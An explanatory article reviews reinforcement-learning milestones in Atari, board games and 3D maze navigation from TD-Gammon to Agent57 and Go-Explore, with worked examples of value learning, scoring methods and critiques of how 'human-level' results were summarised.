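# Game-playing and navigation milestones of the 2010s as evidence of general AI progress

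## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Between about 2013 and 2020, computer programs that learn from experience matched or beat strong human players at Atari video games, Go, chess, poker and two online strategy games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In the same period, related programs learned to find their way through simulated mazes and, later, through digital models of real buildings. Some observers have taken these results as early signs that artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole was advancing quickly. Others have seen them as narrow successes that a few laboratories achieved by applying large amounts of computing power to problems that are easy to simulate.

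In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) summarizes the optimistic reading. He counts games, along with vision, language and science, among four domains in which AI made large and rapid gains over roughly a decade. In games, AI progressed from simple Atari titles to strategy games that demand long-term planning, and in vision, from crude shapes to photorealistic images and video. He attributes the gains mainly to scaling simple algorithms, which means running much the same learning procedure with bigger models, more experience and far more computation, and less to deeper theoretical understanding. He adds that most experts failed to foresee this progress and that those who did often also warn of catastrophe from AI of human-level generality, which makes it important to judge whether games belong on his list.

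The claim runs together three questions:

- Was progress in games fast?
- Were the methods general, or did each game need machinery of its own?
- Did the gains in games foretell gains elsewhere?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, helped run yearly contests for game-playing programs, and in most of them the winning scores rose every year. Togelius (2016) recounts in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* that early entrants in the car-racing contest trained a neural network to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entrants steered with hand-written rules and used learning only for the shape of the track. The programs became, if anything, less interesting as AI even though they drove better.

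Whether the game results were evidence of wider AI progress depends largely on what caused them. If more computation and simple learning rules drove the gains in both games and language, then the game results were an early sample of a wider trend. They were a biased sample if the gains came from features that games have and most of life lacks, such as a perfect simulator and an unambiguous score.

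### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives numerical rewards. In a game, the reward might be the points on the screen, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can.

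This is hard because the result comes late. A player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 20, and the result alone does not show which move to blame. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the "temporal credit assignment" problem. Many systems deal with it by learning a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from each position. A move that leads to a position of lower value is probably a mistake, and the agent can detect that before the game ends.

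A very small maze shows how such estimates arise. Four squares lie in a row: the start, square A, square B and the exit. A fifth square, D, is a dead end that opens off A. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The agent keeps one number, V, for each square, all of them zero at first. After each step it corrects the number for the square it has just left:

V(old) ← V(old) + α × [reward + γ × V(new) − V(old)]

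The bracket is the difference between the agent's previous estimate for the old square and the estimate that its latest step supports. The step size α, here 0.5, sets the fraction of that difference corrected in each update. The discount γ, here 0.9, makes a reward one step further away worth slightly less, so short routes are valued more highly than long ones. The exit's value stays at 0 because the run ends there.

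On its first run, the agent wanders from the start to A, into D, back to A, on to B and out of the maze. Every correction before the last step is zero because the rewards and values involved are all zero. The last step gives V(B) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second run, when the agent reaches A, B has a value of 0.5 and D still has 0, so it goes to B. That step gives V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The step out of the maze then raises V(B) to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. On the third run, the value of the start rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

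| After run | Start | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The estimates spread backwards from the exit, one square per run. If the agent keeps to the direct route, they settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the discounted rewards from each square. In this case the agent doesn't need to store a policy separately, because it can step wherever reward plus discounted value is highest. An agent that always did so might never find a better route than its first, so designers usually make it take a random step now and then.

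### Neural networks, self-play and search

A table of values works for five squares, but backgammon has more than 10^20 positions by Tesauro's estimate, and no program will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. His program TD-Gammon, developed at IBM, therefore replaced the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The board enters the network as a list of numbers. Each node in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the last layer gives the estimate of how the game will end. Because similar positions pass through the same weights, correcting the estimate for one position also shifts the estimates for similar ones, so the network can rate positions that never came up in training.

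Tesauro's learning rule is the maze rule with weights in place of table entries. If Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t and w stands for the weights, then

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with the sum running from k = 1 to t.

The bracket is again the difference between the next estimate and the present one. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate for position k. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At 0 the correction applies only to the latest estimate, and at 1 it also applies at full strength to the estimates for every earlier position in the game. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

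The games came from self-play, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon's network chose the moves for both sides. Its weights were random at first, so it played randomly, and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting an exposed piece, and after some tens of thousands it had picked up subtler ideas. Tesauro also found that larger networks and longer training improved play substantially. Ngo's account centres on this same pattern, which Tesauro observed on a tiny scale. Tesauro's best network without expert features had 40 hidden nodes and trained on 200,000 games.

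A value function estimates how good a position is without looking ahead. Tree search looks ahead: the program considers its possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then picks the line of play with the best result. The number of sequences to consider grows quickly with each further move. According to *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), a history written for the Computer History Museum, a chess player has about 38 moves to choose from at each turn, while a Go player at an empty board has 361. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 2 million sequences in chess and about 17 billion in Go.

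Monte Carlo tree search reduces the work by sampling. In its basic form, it plays many continuations partly at random, counts how often each candidate move led to a win, and spends more samples on the moves that have done well so far. Search is also easy to combine with learning, because a program can look a few moves ahead and use a value function to evaluate the positions it reaches. The second version of TD-Gammon did this with a shallow search, and AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, did it on a far larger scale.

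### Two ways of keeping score

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose that random play earns 200 points, a human tester 5,200 and the agent 3,700. The agent's score is (3,700 − 200) / (5,200 − 200), or 70%. This percentage depends heavily on the choice of human tester. If the laboratory had hired one who earned 10,200 points, the same agent would score 35%.

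For games between two opponents the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player who is 200 rating points ahead should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 points per game, and one who is 400 ahead should average about 0.91. Ratings are based on results within one pool of players. A chess program's rating can therefore be compared with its own earlier ratings and with those of human masters, but a rating of 3,000 in chess can't be compared with 3,000 in Go. Neither rating measures how far a player is from perfect play.

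### Milestones, benchmarks and two kinds of generality

*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) distinguishes benchmarks from milestones, two kinds of evidence that press reports tend to blur. A benchmark is a set of test cases that pose different challenges, ideally all the kinds that a system will meet in its intended use. A milestone is one problem in one environment under fixed constraints, such as beating the champion at a single game. Reaching a milestone may advance the state of the art considerably and still support few general conclusions. A winning program usually combines several components and needs costly hardware and large datasets. It is often also the only program of its class, so outsiders have nothing to compare it with, and they cannot afford to test which components account for its success.

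Togelius points out that the Atari benchmark contains a finite number of games that everybody knows, so a designer can tune a system to them. In response, he and his colleagues set up a competition in which entrants submit a program to a server, where it plays ten games that only the organisers have seen. This is closer to a test of generality, though all the games are two-dimensional and arcade-style.

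"General" can describe a method or a system. A general method is one training procedure that works on many tasks and produces a separate system for each. A general system is one trained system that can do many tasks, including new ones. DeepMind's Atari work of the mid-2010s produced a general method. The same procedure learned many games, but each game needed its own training, which Togelius puts at millions of plays. By the end of the period DeepMind had Agent57, which could learn 57 Atari games. MIT Technology Review called it more versatile than earlier game-playing programs but noted that most of the best deep-learning models were still good at only one thing. A reader who hears that "an AI mastered 57 games" may well picture a general system that can play all 57.

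A general method is not automatically adopted in new areas. Volz and Naujoks observe that after a decade of success in research competitions, Monte Carlo tree search had not had similar success in the commercial games industry. They suggest that one reason may be the effort needed to learn to use it. If a technique can succeed in research games without similar success in commercial ones, the claim that it will transfer to medicine or engineering needs separate evidence.

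### Why researchers chose games

Games offered a clear score. Tesauro writes that board games are attractive because they are complex enough to challenge an expert, yet have well-defined inputs and measures of success, and because a computer can easily simulate the board, the rules and the outcome.

Fast simulation mattered just as much, because trial-and-error learning needs many trials. Togelius began his doctorate intending to evolve software for robots. Each robot would have had to attempt a task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes per attempt. Even a simple experiment would have taken days, and longer when something broke, as it usually did. A modern computer can make millions of board-game moves per second and run many video games at many times their normal speed.

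Games also came with a long record of human play. People have played Go since before the fourth century BCE, and chess and Go have professionals, rankings and archives of expert games. Laboratories could use the existing rankings to compare their programs with human players, and could use the archives as training data. Few other tasks offered all of this, so success in games is weak evidence of how well a program would do at tasks that offer none of it.

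### Where things stood around 2010

By the 2010s, machines had been learning mazes for sixty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a maze-solving machine at Bell Laboratories. Cyberneticzoo's *1950 – Maze-Solving Mouse* dates it to 1950 and his better-known mouse, "Theseus", to 1952, but MIT News' *Shannon collection shows wit and whimsy* dates Theseus to 1950. Sugimoto, in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, counts two machines, both for five-by-five mazes, and notes that Bell Labs at first regarded them as experiments in telephone switching.

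The mouse was a wooden body with a magnet inside, and the learning took place in relays under the floor. TIME's *Mouse with a Memory* reports that on its first run it bumped into walls until it found the goal by chance. On its second run, it reached the goal in 12 to 15 seconds without touching anything. If Shannon put it in an unfamiliar part of the maze, it searched until it reached a familiar square and then went straight to the goal. The relays stored the successful moves for one layout. Elliott's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* quotes Shannon describing the machine as able to forget a solution that no longer applied. Forgetting allowed a new search but carried no skill over to the new maze.

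TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, was the strongest precedent for what came later. Its first version lost by about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games against leading players. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games are too few to settle who is stronger in a game with dice, but Robertie judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. It is less clear how general the method was. A network that received only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level. The near-championship versions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand from expert knowledge, and they handled the doubling of stakes with a formula that he added after training. Similar results were also slow to follow, and Go had no learning program of that standing for more than twenty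 years.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead searched enormous numbers of positions by brute force. Chess programs of its kind judged those positions with evaluation functions that programmers had written in advance. Hsu concludes that Deep Blue showed how little intelligence grandmaster chess requires once enough raw computing power is available. Its approach had no obvious extension to Go, which has 361 opening moves and some 10^170 possible positions. Monte Carlo tree search had greatly improved Go programs by 2010, but they still played at amateur level, and Togelius writes that until shortly before AlphaGo the best of them were no match for good human players.

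A technique from outside games changed this. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep neural network trained on graphics processors, chips made for drawing video games. By the end of 2013 DeepMind had trained a network of the same broad type to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

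## Atari games: one learning method for many games

DeepMind took its Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment, free software that presents games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, as reinforcement-learning problems. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it to test whether one method could become competent at many tasks without being tailored to each (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). Researchers who try a method on a few problems of their own making may fit the method to those problems and overlook how much expert work it would take to apply it to new ones. Bellemare and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble practical settings, and made by independent designers. The Atari 2600 had over 500 games designed to challenge people, including shooters, puzzles and sports games.

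Every game has the same interface. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, picks one of 18 joystick actions and gets the change in score as its reward. The software runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the console's speed. It can also save and restore the exact state of a game, which became important for the hardest games.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers using the software tune a method on a few games, then test it, ideally only once, on games not used for tuning. They tuned their own methods on five games and selected 50 others for testing. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the rest. Learning methods beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games, but no single method did well on all of them.

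### How a deep Q-network turns pixels into moves

Most of those early methods used features that people had designed, such as which colours appear in which tile of the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) let a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), learn its own features. Q(s, a) is an action value, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knows these values can pick the action with the highest one without predicting what each action leads to.

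The program shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Two layers of the network slide small filters across the images to pick out visual patterns. A third layer of 256 nodes combines the results, and the output layer gives one number for each available action. During training, the share of moves the program chooses at random falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

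To learn, the network compares its estimate with a target, much as in the maze example. After action a in situation s, the agent receives reward r and sees situation s′. The target and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, are

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taking the best next action a′

loss = (y − Q(s, a))²

Suppose the agent breaks a brick for a reward of 1, the network rates the best next action at 0.8, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1.792. If the network rated the chosen action at 1.5, the error is 0.292 and the loss, its square, is about 0.085. Training then changes every weight slightly to bring the estimate closer to the target. When the game ends, the target is just the reward, r.

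Earlier attempts to combine this rule with neural networks were often unstable, partly because consecutive frames look alike and the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. An agent that mostly moves left, for example, soon trains almost entirely on the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with a replay memory. The program stores the last million steps, each with its situation, action, reward and next situation, and trains on 32 of them drawn at random. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

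The target also causes trouble because it comes from the network being trained, so each correction to the network moves the target. The version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 added a target network, a second copy of the weights that computes y and stays frozen between updates. The program copies the current weights into the target network every 10,000 steps, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015).

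Score scales differ enormously between games, so the designers also counted every gain in training as +1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but the agent could not distinguish small gains from large ones. The only exception to the shared settings in 2013 was in Space Invaders, where the agent chose an action on every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to it at the usual interval.

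### What DQN achieved

The 2013 version played seven games. It beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The expert's score was the median after about two hours of play on each game. The agent averaged 1,952 points on Q*bert, where the expert scored 18,900, and 1,705 on Seaquest, where the expert scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed these low scores to the games' need for long-term strategy.

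The 2015 version learned 49 games with one set of settings, and the human baseline was now a professional games tester. Training took 200 million frames per game, or about a week on one graphics processor. Each test lasted up to five minutes of play and began with a random number of idle moves, so that the agent didn't always start from the same moment. Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint the scores, which put DQN at or above the tester on 23 of the 49 games. It reached 2,539% on Video Pinball, 1,708% on Boxing and 1,327% on Breakout. Its low scores included 7% on Asteroids, 6% on Frostbite, 2.5% on Private Eye and zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

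Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could memorise a sequence of moves. To check this, researchers started DQN from 100 points sampled from a human expert's play of each game and let games run for up to 30 minutes. Its median score fell from 93.5% to 47.5%. Memorised openings may explain part of that drop, but the games were also longer than in the earlier test.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that the learning rule tends to overestimate the value of actions because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. If 18 actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 17/19 on average, or about 0.9. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network. With that change and some tuning, the median from the human starting points rose to 116.7%, which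 suggests that much of DQN's weakness there could be fixed.

### Why the average misleads

Different ways of summarizing DQN's 2015 scores on 49 games give different impressions of its performance. All the figures in this table come from those same scores.

| Summary | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 241% |
| Mean without the three highest games | 136% |
| Mean of the middle 25 games | 102% |
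| Median | 93.5% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 72% |
| Lowest game | 0% |

DQN averaged more than twice the human score across 49 games but lost to the human tester on most of them. Three games account for almost half of the total behind the mean. One of them is Video Pinball, where the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points, so any decent agent gets an enormous percentage. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reports a faster version of DQN that reached 10,848% on the same game. Substituting that one score would raise DQN's mean from 241% to about 411% without changing the median.

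Bellemare and colleagues had warned before DQN existed that outliers can distort an average. In their results, one method looked far better on average only because of its score on Zaxxon. The median resists such outliers, but it doesn't reflect how low the lowest scores are. DQN could have gone from zero to 90% on every game it had failed at without changing its median.

### Montezuma's Revenge and rare rewards

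In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves from room to room, avoiding hazards and collecting keys. Random play and DQN both scored zero, while the human tester scored 4,367. As in the maze, the agent has nothing to learn from until it reaches its first reward by chance.

An agent can reach a maze exit by wandering, but hard Atari games may require hundreds of actions before the first reward. If the agent had to pass six obstacles to reach that reward, with a one-in-twenty chance of passing each by random moves, it would succeed about once in 64 million attempts. It would learn nothing from the failures about which moves had helped.

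A perfect simulator of the game doesn't solve the problem either. Bellemare and colleagues tried tree search using the emulator itself as the simulator. Search beat the learning methods and the baselines on 49 of 55 games, but Montezuma's Revenge was among the exceptions because its rewards were too many steps away for the search to reach. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) instead started training from moments saved during human play. This substantially improved results on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but it relied on a person to do some of the exploring.

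### Agent57: passing the human reference on every game

DeepMind's next approach was to reward curiosity. An agent called Never Give Up receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it has something to learn from even when the score stands still:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus depends on how new a situation is, both within the current game and across all of training. The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. Never Give Up did well on hard-exploration games but failed on others that older agents played easily.

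*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made three main changes to the earlier Never Give Up agent. The first was a controller that chooses among 32 combinations of β, the weight on the exploration bonus, and the discount γ, favouring those that have recently led to high scores. The discount matters most in Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of the run and depends on gates passed or missed long before. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, and with γ at 0.9999 it counts for about 0.90. A high γ made learning unstable in other games, so the agent needed a way to choose γ for each game.

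Their second change was to use separate networks for game rewards and novelty bonuses, which can conflict. In a small test world where touching a coin ended the episode, a policy rewarded for novelty learned to avoid the coin so that it could keep exploring. Third, they doubled the length of play over which the network learns to link actions to their effects, which helped most in Solaris.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to exceed the human reference on all 57 games in the set that had become standard. It passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. Badia and colleagues compared it with Never Give Up and two other DeepMind agents, R2D2 and MuZero. The fifth percentile in the table shows performance on the weakest few games.

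| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | 5th percentile | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | 3,422% | 1,360% | 95.1% | 64.1% | 51 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 94.3% | 50.3% | 52 |
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 0.03% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 116.7% | 57 |

Agent57 improved on the other agents in games where they had learned nothing, but not on the mean or median score. MuZero clearly beat it on both, and R2D2 matched it on the median. MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random on Venture. If the question is whether one method can handle many kinds of task, Venture should count as much as Beam Rider, and by that standard progress between 2015 and 2020 was slower than the twentyfold rise in the mean suggests.

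The result is also an imperfect test of generality. Badia and colleagues measured the effect of each change on ten difficult games from the same 57. That is a sensible way to improve an agent, but the 57 games were by then familiar to researchers, and Bellemare and colleagues had recommended testing on unseen games.

### How Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge

At almost the same time, a team that had worked mostly at Uber tried a different approach to the hard games. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that curious agents fail because they lose track of promising places they have already found, and because their random moves keep them from getting back there.

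Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game and the best route it has found to each. It reduces each screen to a coarse greyscale image, so similar-looking moments count as one place. The program picks a place from the archive, returns to it, and makes up to 100 random moves. It adds any new places to the archive, and if it finds a better route to a known place, it replaces the old one. Once the program has found high-scoring routes, a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a network that can cope with small disturbances.

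In its main form, Go-Explore returned to a place by restoring the emulator's saved state, which no human player can do, rather than by playing its way back. In a second form, the researchers also told it what matters in the game. They wrote small programs that read the player's room, position, keys and level from the screen, and the archive used these facts instead of the coarse image. A third form learned to play its way back without restoring saved states, but it still used the hand-picked facts.

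| Version of Go-Explore | Restores saved states | Hand-picked facts | Mean score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse images | Yes | No | 43,791 |
| Game knowledge | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| Learned return | No | Yes | 97,728 |

The previous best score under the same test rules was 11,618, and the average human score was 4,753. Go-Explore's highest score also exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million. The agent still beats the human average by a wide margin when either the saved states or the hand-picked facts are removed. However, Ecoffet and colleagues tested the version that learns to return to earlier states, instead of restoring saved ones, only with the hand-picked facts, so how well the method works without both aids is unknown. Outside Atari, Go-Explore trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a chosen shelf in 99% of trials, again using saved states and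 hand-picked facts. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames of the same task.

The two teams' claims are hard to compare because they tested under different rules. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already shown how much evaluation methods had diverged. Ecoffet and colleagues followed a standard that uses "sticky actions", in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's last move instead of carrying out the new one, making memorised sequences unreliable. They objected that Agent57 had faced easier, mostly deterministic games. But although Go-Explore found routes with above-human scores in all 55 games they tried, they trained and tested final networks on only 11 and relied on other researchers' agents for the rest.

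### What "human level" meant

Beating the reference human on every game does not show that an agent can match the best players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor of DQN that combined several improvements, had a median of about 200%. Agent57's 1,933% is much closer but still less than half the world-record median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likewise calls claims of superhuman play misleading and proposes comparing agents with world records.

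The human scores used as a reference also vary between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its human scores to the 2015 DQN paper, but several differ from those that van Hasselt and colleagues reprint from the same paper. The human score on Boxing, for example, is 12.1 in one list and 4.3 in the other. Using the higher human score lowers DQN's result from 1,708% to 598% on Boxing and from 26% to 12% on Seaquest.

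### One network per game, and research since

All these agents used a general learning method but trained a separate network for each game, so the network that excelled at Breakout could not play Pong.

Training a single agent to play many games is a different goal, and the results are uneven. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that JAT, an agent that learns many tasks together, scored 772% of the human reference on Boxing and 270% on Assault, but 17% on Alien, 2% on Beam Rider and 1% on Asteroids. DQN, which used a separate network for each game, had passed the human score on Beam Rider in 2015.

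*AtariBench* (2026) tested general vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 Atari games. Ready-made reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on a single game, were available for 16 of those games and came first in 14. Each test lasted only 30 seconds, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long-range planning, but it shows that training on a single game still gives an advantage.

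Atari games have meanwhile become a standard research benchmark. Some researchers have reduced the number of frames an agent needs to learn. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57. After 1 billion frames, MEME scored higher on Asteroids than Agent57 had after 90 billion, but not on Alien. Others refine the older Q-learning rule. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports a variant that beats Double DQN by 31% on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. This measure prevents an extreme score on a game like Video Pinball from inflating the result, but it also leaves out the games an agent fails at. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 26 games and only 5 million frames, and still compares results with the human scores from 2015.

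Newer tools change how researchers run the games more than the games themselves. *JAXtari* (2026) offers a faster environment that researchers can easily modify. *Physical Atari* (2026) uses robots that must learn in real time and cannot speed up the game or restore a saved state.

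## Navigation: from mazes to unfamiliar buildings

Most Atari games show the whole playing area at once. In a first-person maze, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and two corridors can look identical. It has to search for a goal that is out of sight and remember the location if it will need to return. A robot in a house or office faces much the same problem, so success in mazes seemed to bring game-playing methods closer to practical use.

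Roboticists usually handle navigation with simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot builds a map from its sensor readings while estimating its position on that map, and a separate planner finds a route. DeepMind tested whether an agent could instead learn to navigate as a by-product of pursuing reward, with no map or planner built in.

### Learning a maze from first-person images

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in simulated 3D mazes. At each step the agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and chose one of eight actions, such as turning slightly or accelerating forwards. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a random spot in the maze, from which it had to find the goal again. Apples and strawberries earned 1 or 2 points and encouraged exploration. Each episode left time for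 several visits to the goal, so remembering the way there helped the agent score more points.

The learning method is called actor-critic, and it uses a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, which here gives a probability for each action, and the critic is a value function. After a stretch of n steps, the program computes the advantage, the amount by which events turned out better than the critic's estimate:

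advantage = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(new) − V(old)

Suppose the critic rates the agent's position at 4. The agent turns left, collects an apple worth 1 and reaches a position that the critic rates at 5. With γ at 0.99, the advantage of that step is 1 + 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 1.95. Training then makes a left turn from the original position more likely and raises the critic's estimate of that position. A negative advantage would have made the turn less likely. Sixteen copies of the agent play at once and update one shared set of weights, which makes learning faster and more stable.

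A single image doesn't show which of two identical corridors the agent is in, so the network also needs a memory. Mirowski and colleagues stacked two long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, each of which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. The first layer receives the processed image and the latest reward, and the second also receives the agent's speed and previous action. The researchers expected the first layer to link rewards to places and the second to use those links to choose moves.

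Goals are rare, so the reward alone gives the network little to learn from. The designers therefore added auxiliary tasks, extra predictions that the network has to make during training:

- **Depth.** The network predicts how far away the surfaces in view are, on a coarse grid of 4 by 16 points, by sorting each point into one of eight distance bands. The game engine supplies the right answers.
- **Loop closure.** The network predicts whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode. The right answer is yes if the agent is within about one square of an earlier position and has been at least two squares away in between.

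The program adds the corrections from these tasks to those from the actor-critic rule, each multiplied by a weight. Learning to make these predictions forces the shared layers to pick up information about walls, distances and movement, which the policy can then use to choose moves. Depth helped more as something to predict than as an extra input, presumably because predicting it gave the network a correction at every step.

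### The human comparison

Mirowski and colleagues described their agents as "approaching human-level performance" even when the goal moved frequently. They compared the agents with one professional game player, and this table gives the agents' scores as percentages of that player's score. The last column is for the agent with two memory layers, the additional inputs and depth prediction.

| Maze | No memory | One memory layer | Full agent with depth prediction |
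|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 83% | 103% | 125% |
| Large, fixed goal | 47% | 91% | 116% |
| Small, new goal each episode | 58% | 61% | 91% |
| Large, new goal each episode | 40% | 33% | 59% |

Each figure averages the best five of 64 training runs with different settings. More importantly, the agents were tested in the same mazes they had trained in. When the goal also stayed in the same place, an agent could learn the route during training, much as the agent in the five-square maze did, and even an agent without memory reached 83% of the human score in the small maze.

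The mazes with moving goals are a better test of memory. In the small one, the best agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to find the goal for the first time and 7.1 seconds to return to it. In the large one, it found the goal in only 79 of 100 episodes, and it took 15.4 seconds the first time and 15.0 seconds on later visits, so it evidently gained almost nothing from having been there before.

There was still good evidence that the network had learned something about space. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the agent's location from the network's memory layer. In the small maze with moving goals, it picked the right square out of 50 about 86% of the time, compared with about 51% for the two simpler agents. But it is much easier to know one's position in a maze after millions of steps of practice there than to work it out in a new one.

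A second DeepMind agent, UNREAL, came closer to testing that. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, combined the same actor-critic method with auxiliary tasks that need no depth readings from the game engine. In one task, the network learns how to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. In another, it predicts from three recent frames whether a reward will follow. The program picks examples so that half end in a reward, although rewards are rare in play. On Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the actor-critic method alone, and learned about ten times faster.

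Some Labyrinth levels generate new mazes, so an agent can't succeed there by memorising one layout. However, because the score counts every apple and every visit to the goal, an agent that explores efficiently can do well without remembering the way back.

Neuroscience suggested another approach. Mammals can head straight for a hidden goal across ground they have never covered. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, explain how the brain might do this with grid cells, which fire in a regular spatial pattern and together encode the animal's location. From the codes for two places, the brain could compute the direction and distance between them. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind gave a maze agent a network trained to track the agent's position. Grid-like patterns had emerged in the network, and the agent used it to head for goals and take shortcuts.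 A later paper, *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, reports that people and agents with recurrent memory both mix this direct navigation with following known steps from place to place. These parallels are interesting for brain science, but an agent can resemble a brain in these ways and still do badly in an unfamiliar maze.

### A thousand training mazes and a hundred new ones

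In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues separated exploring a maze from using what an agent has learned about it. They generated 1,100 random mazes, trained a simplified version of the agent from Mirowski and colleagues on up to 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 100.

The main measure divides the time an agent takes to first find the goal by its average time to return to it. If it first reaches the goal at step 300 and returns three times by step 750, each return took 150 steps on average and the ratio is 2. An agent that remembers nothing useful should get a ratio of about 1. A second measure divides the distance the agent travels on its return trips by the approximate length of the shortest routes.

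When the agent was trained and tested in one maze with a fixed goal, it followed nearly the shortest path. When the goal moved between episodes but the maze stayed the same, it reached the goal faster on return visits than on its first, though by indirect routes. On the 100 new mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable use of the map. Going from 10 training mazes to 100 increased the reward, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not. They suspect that the agent had learned a way to explore that works well on average, and that 100 mazes provided enough variety for this.

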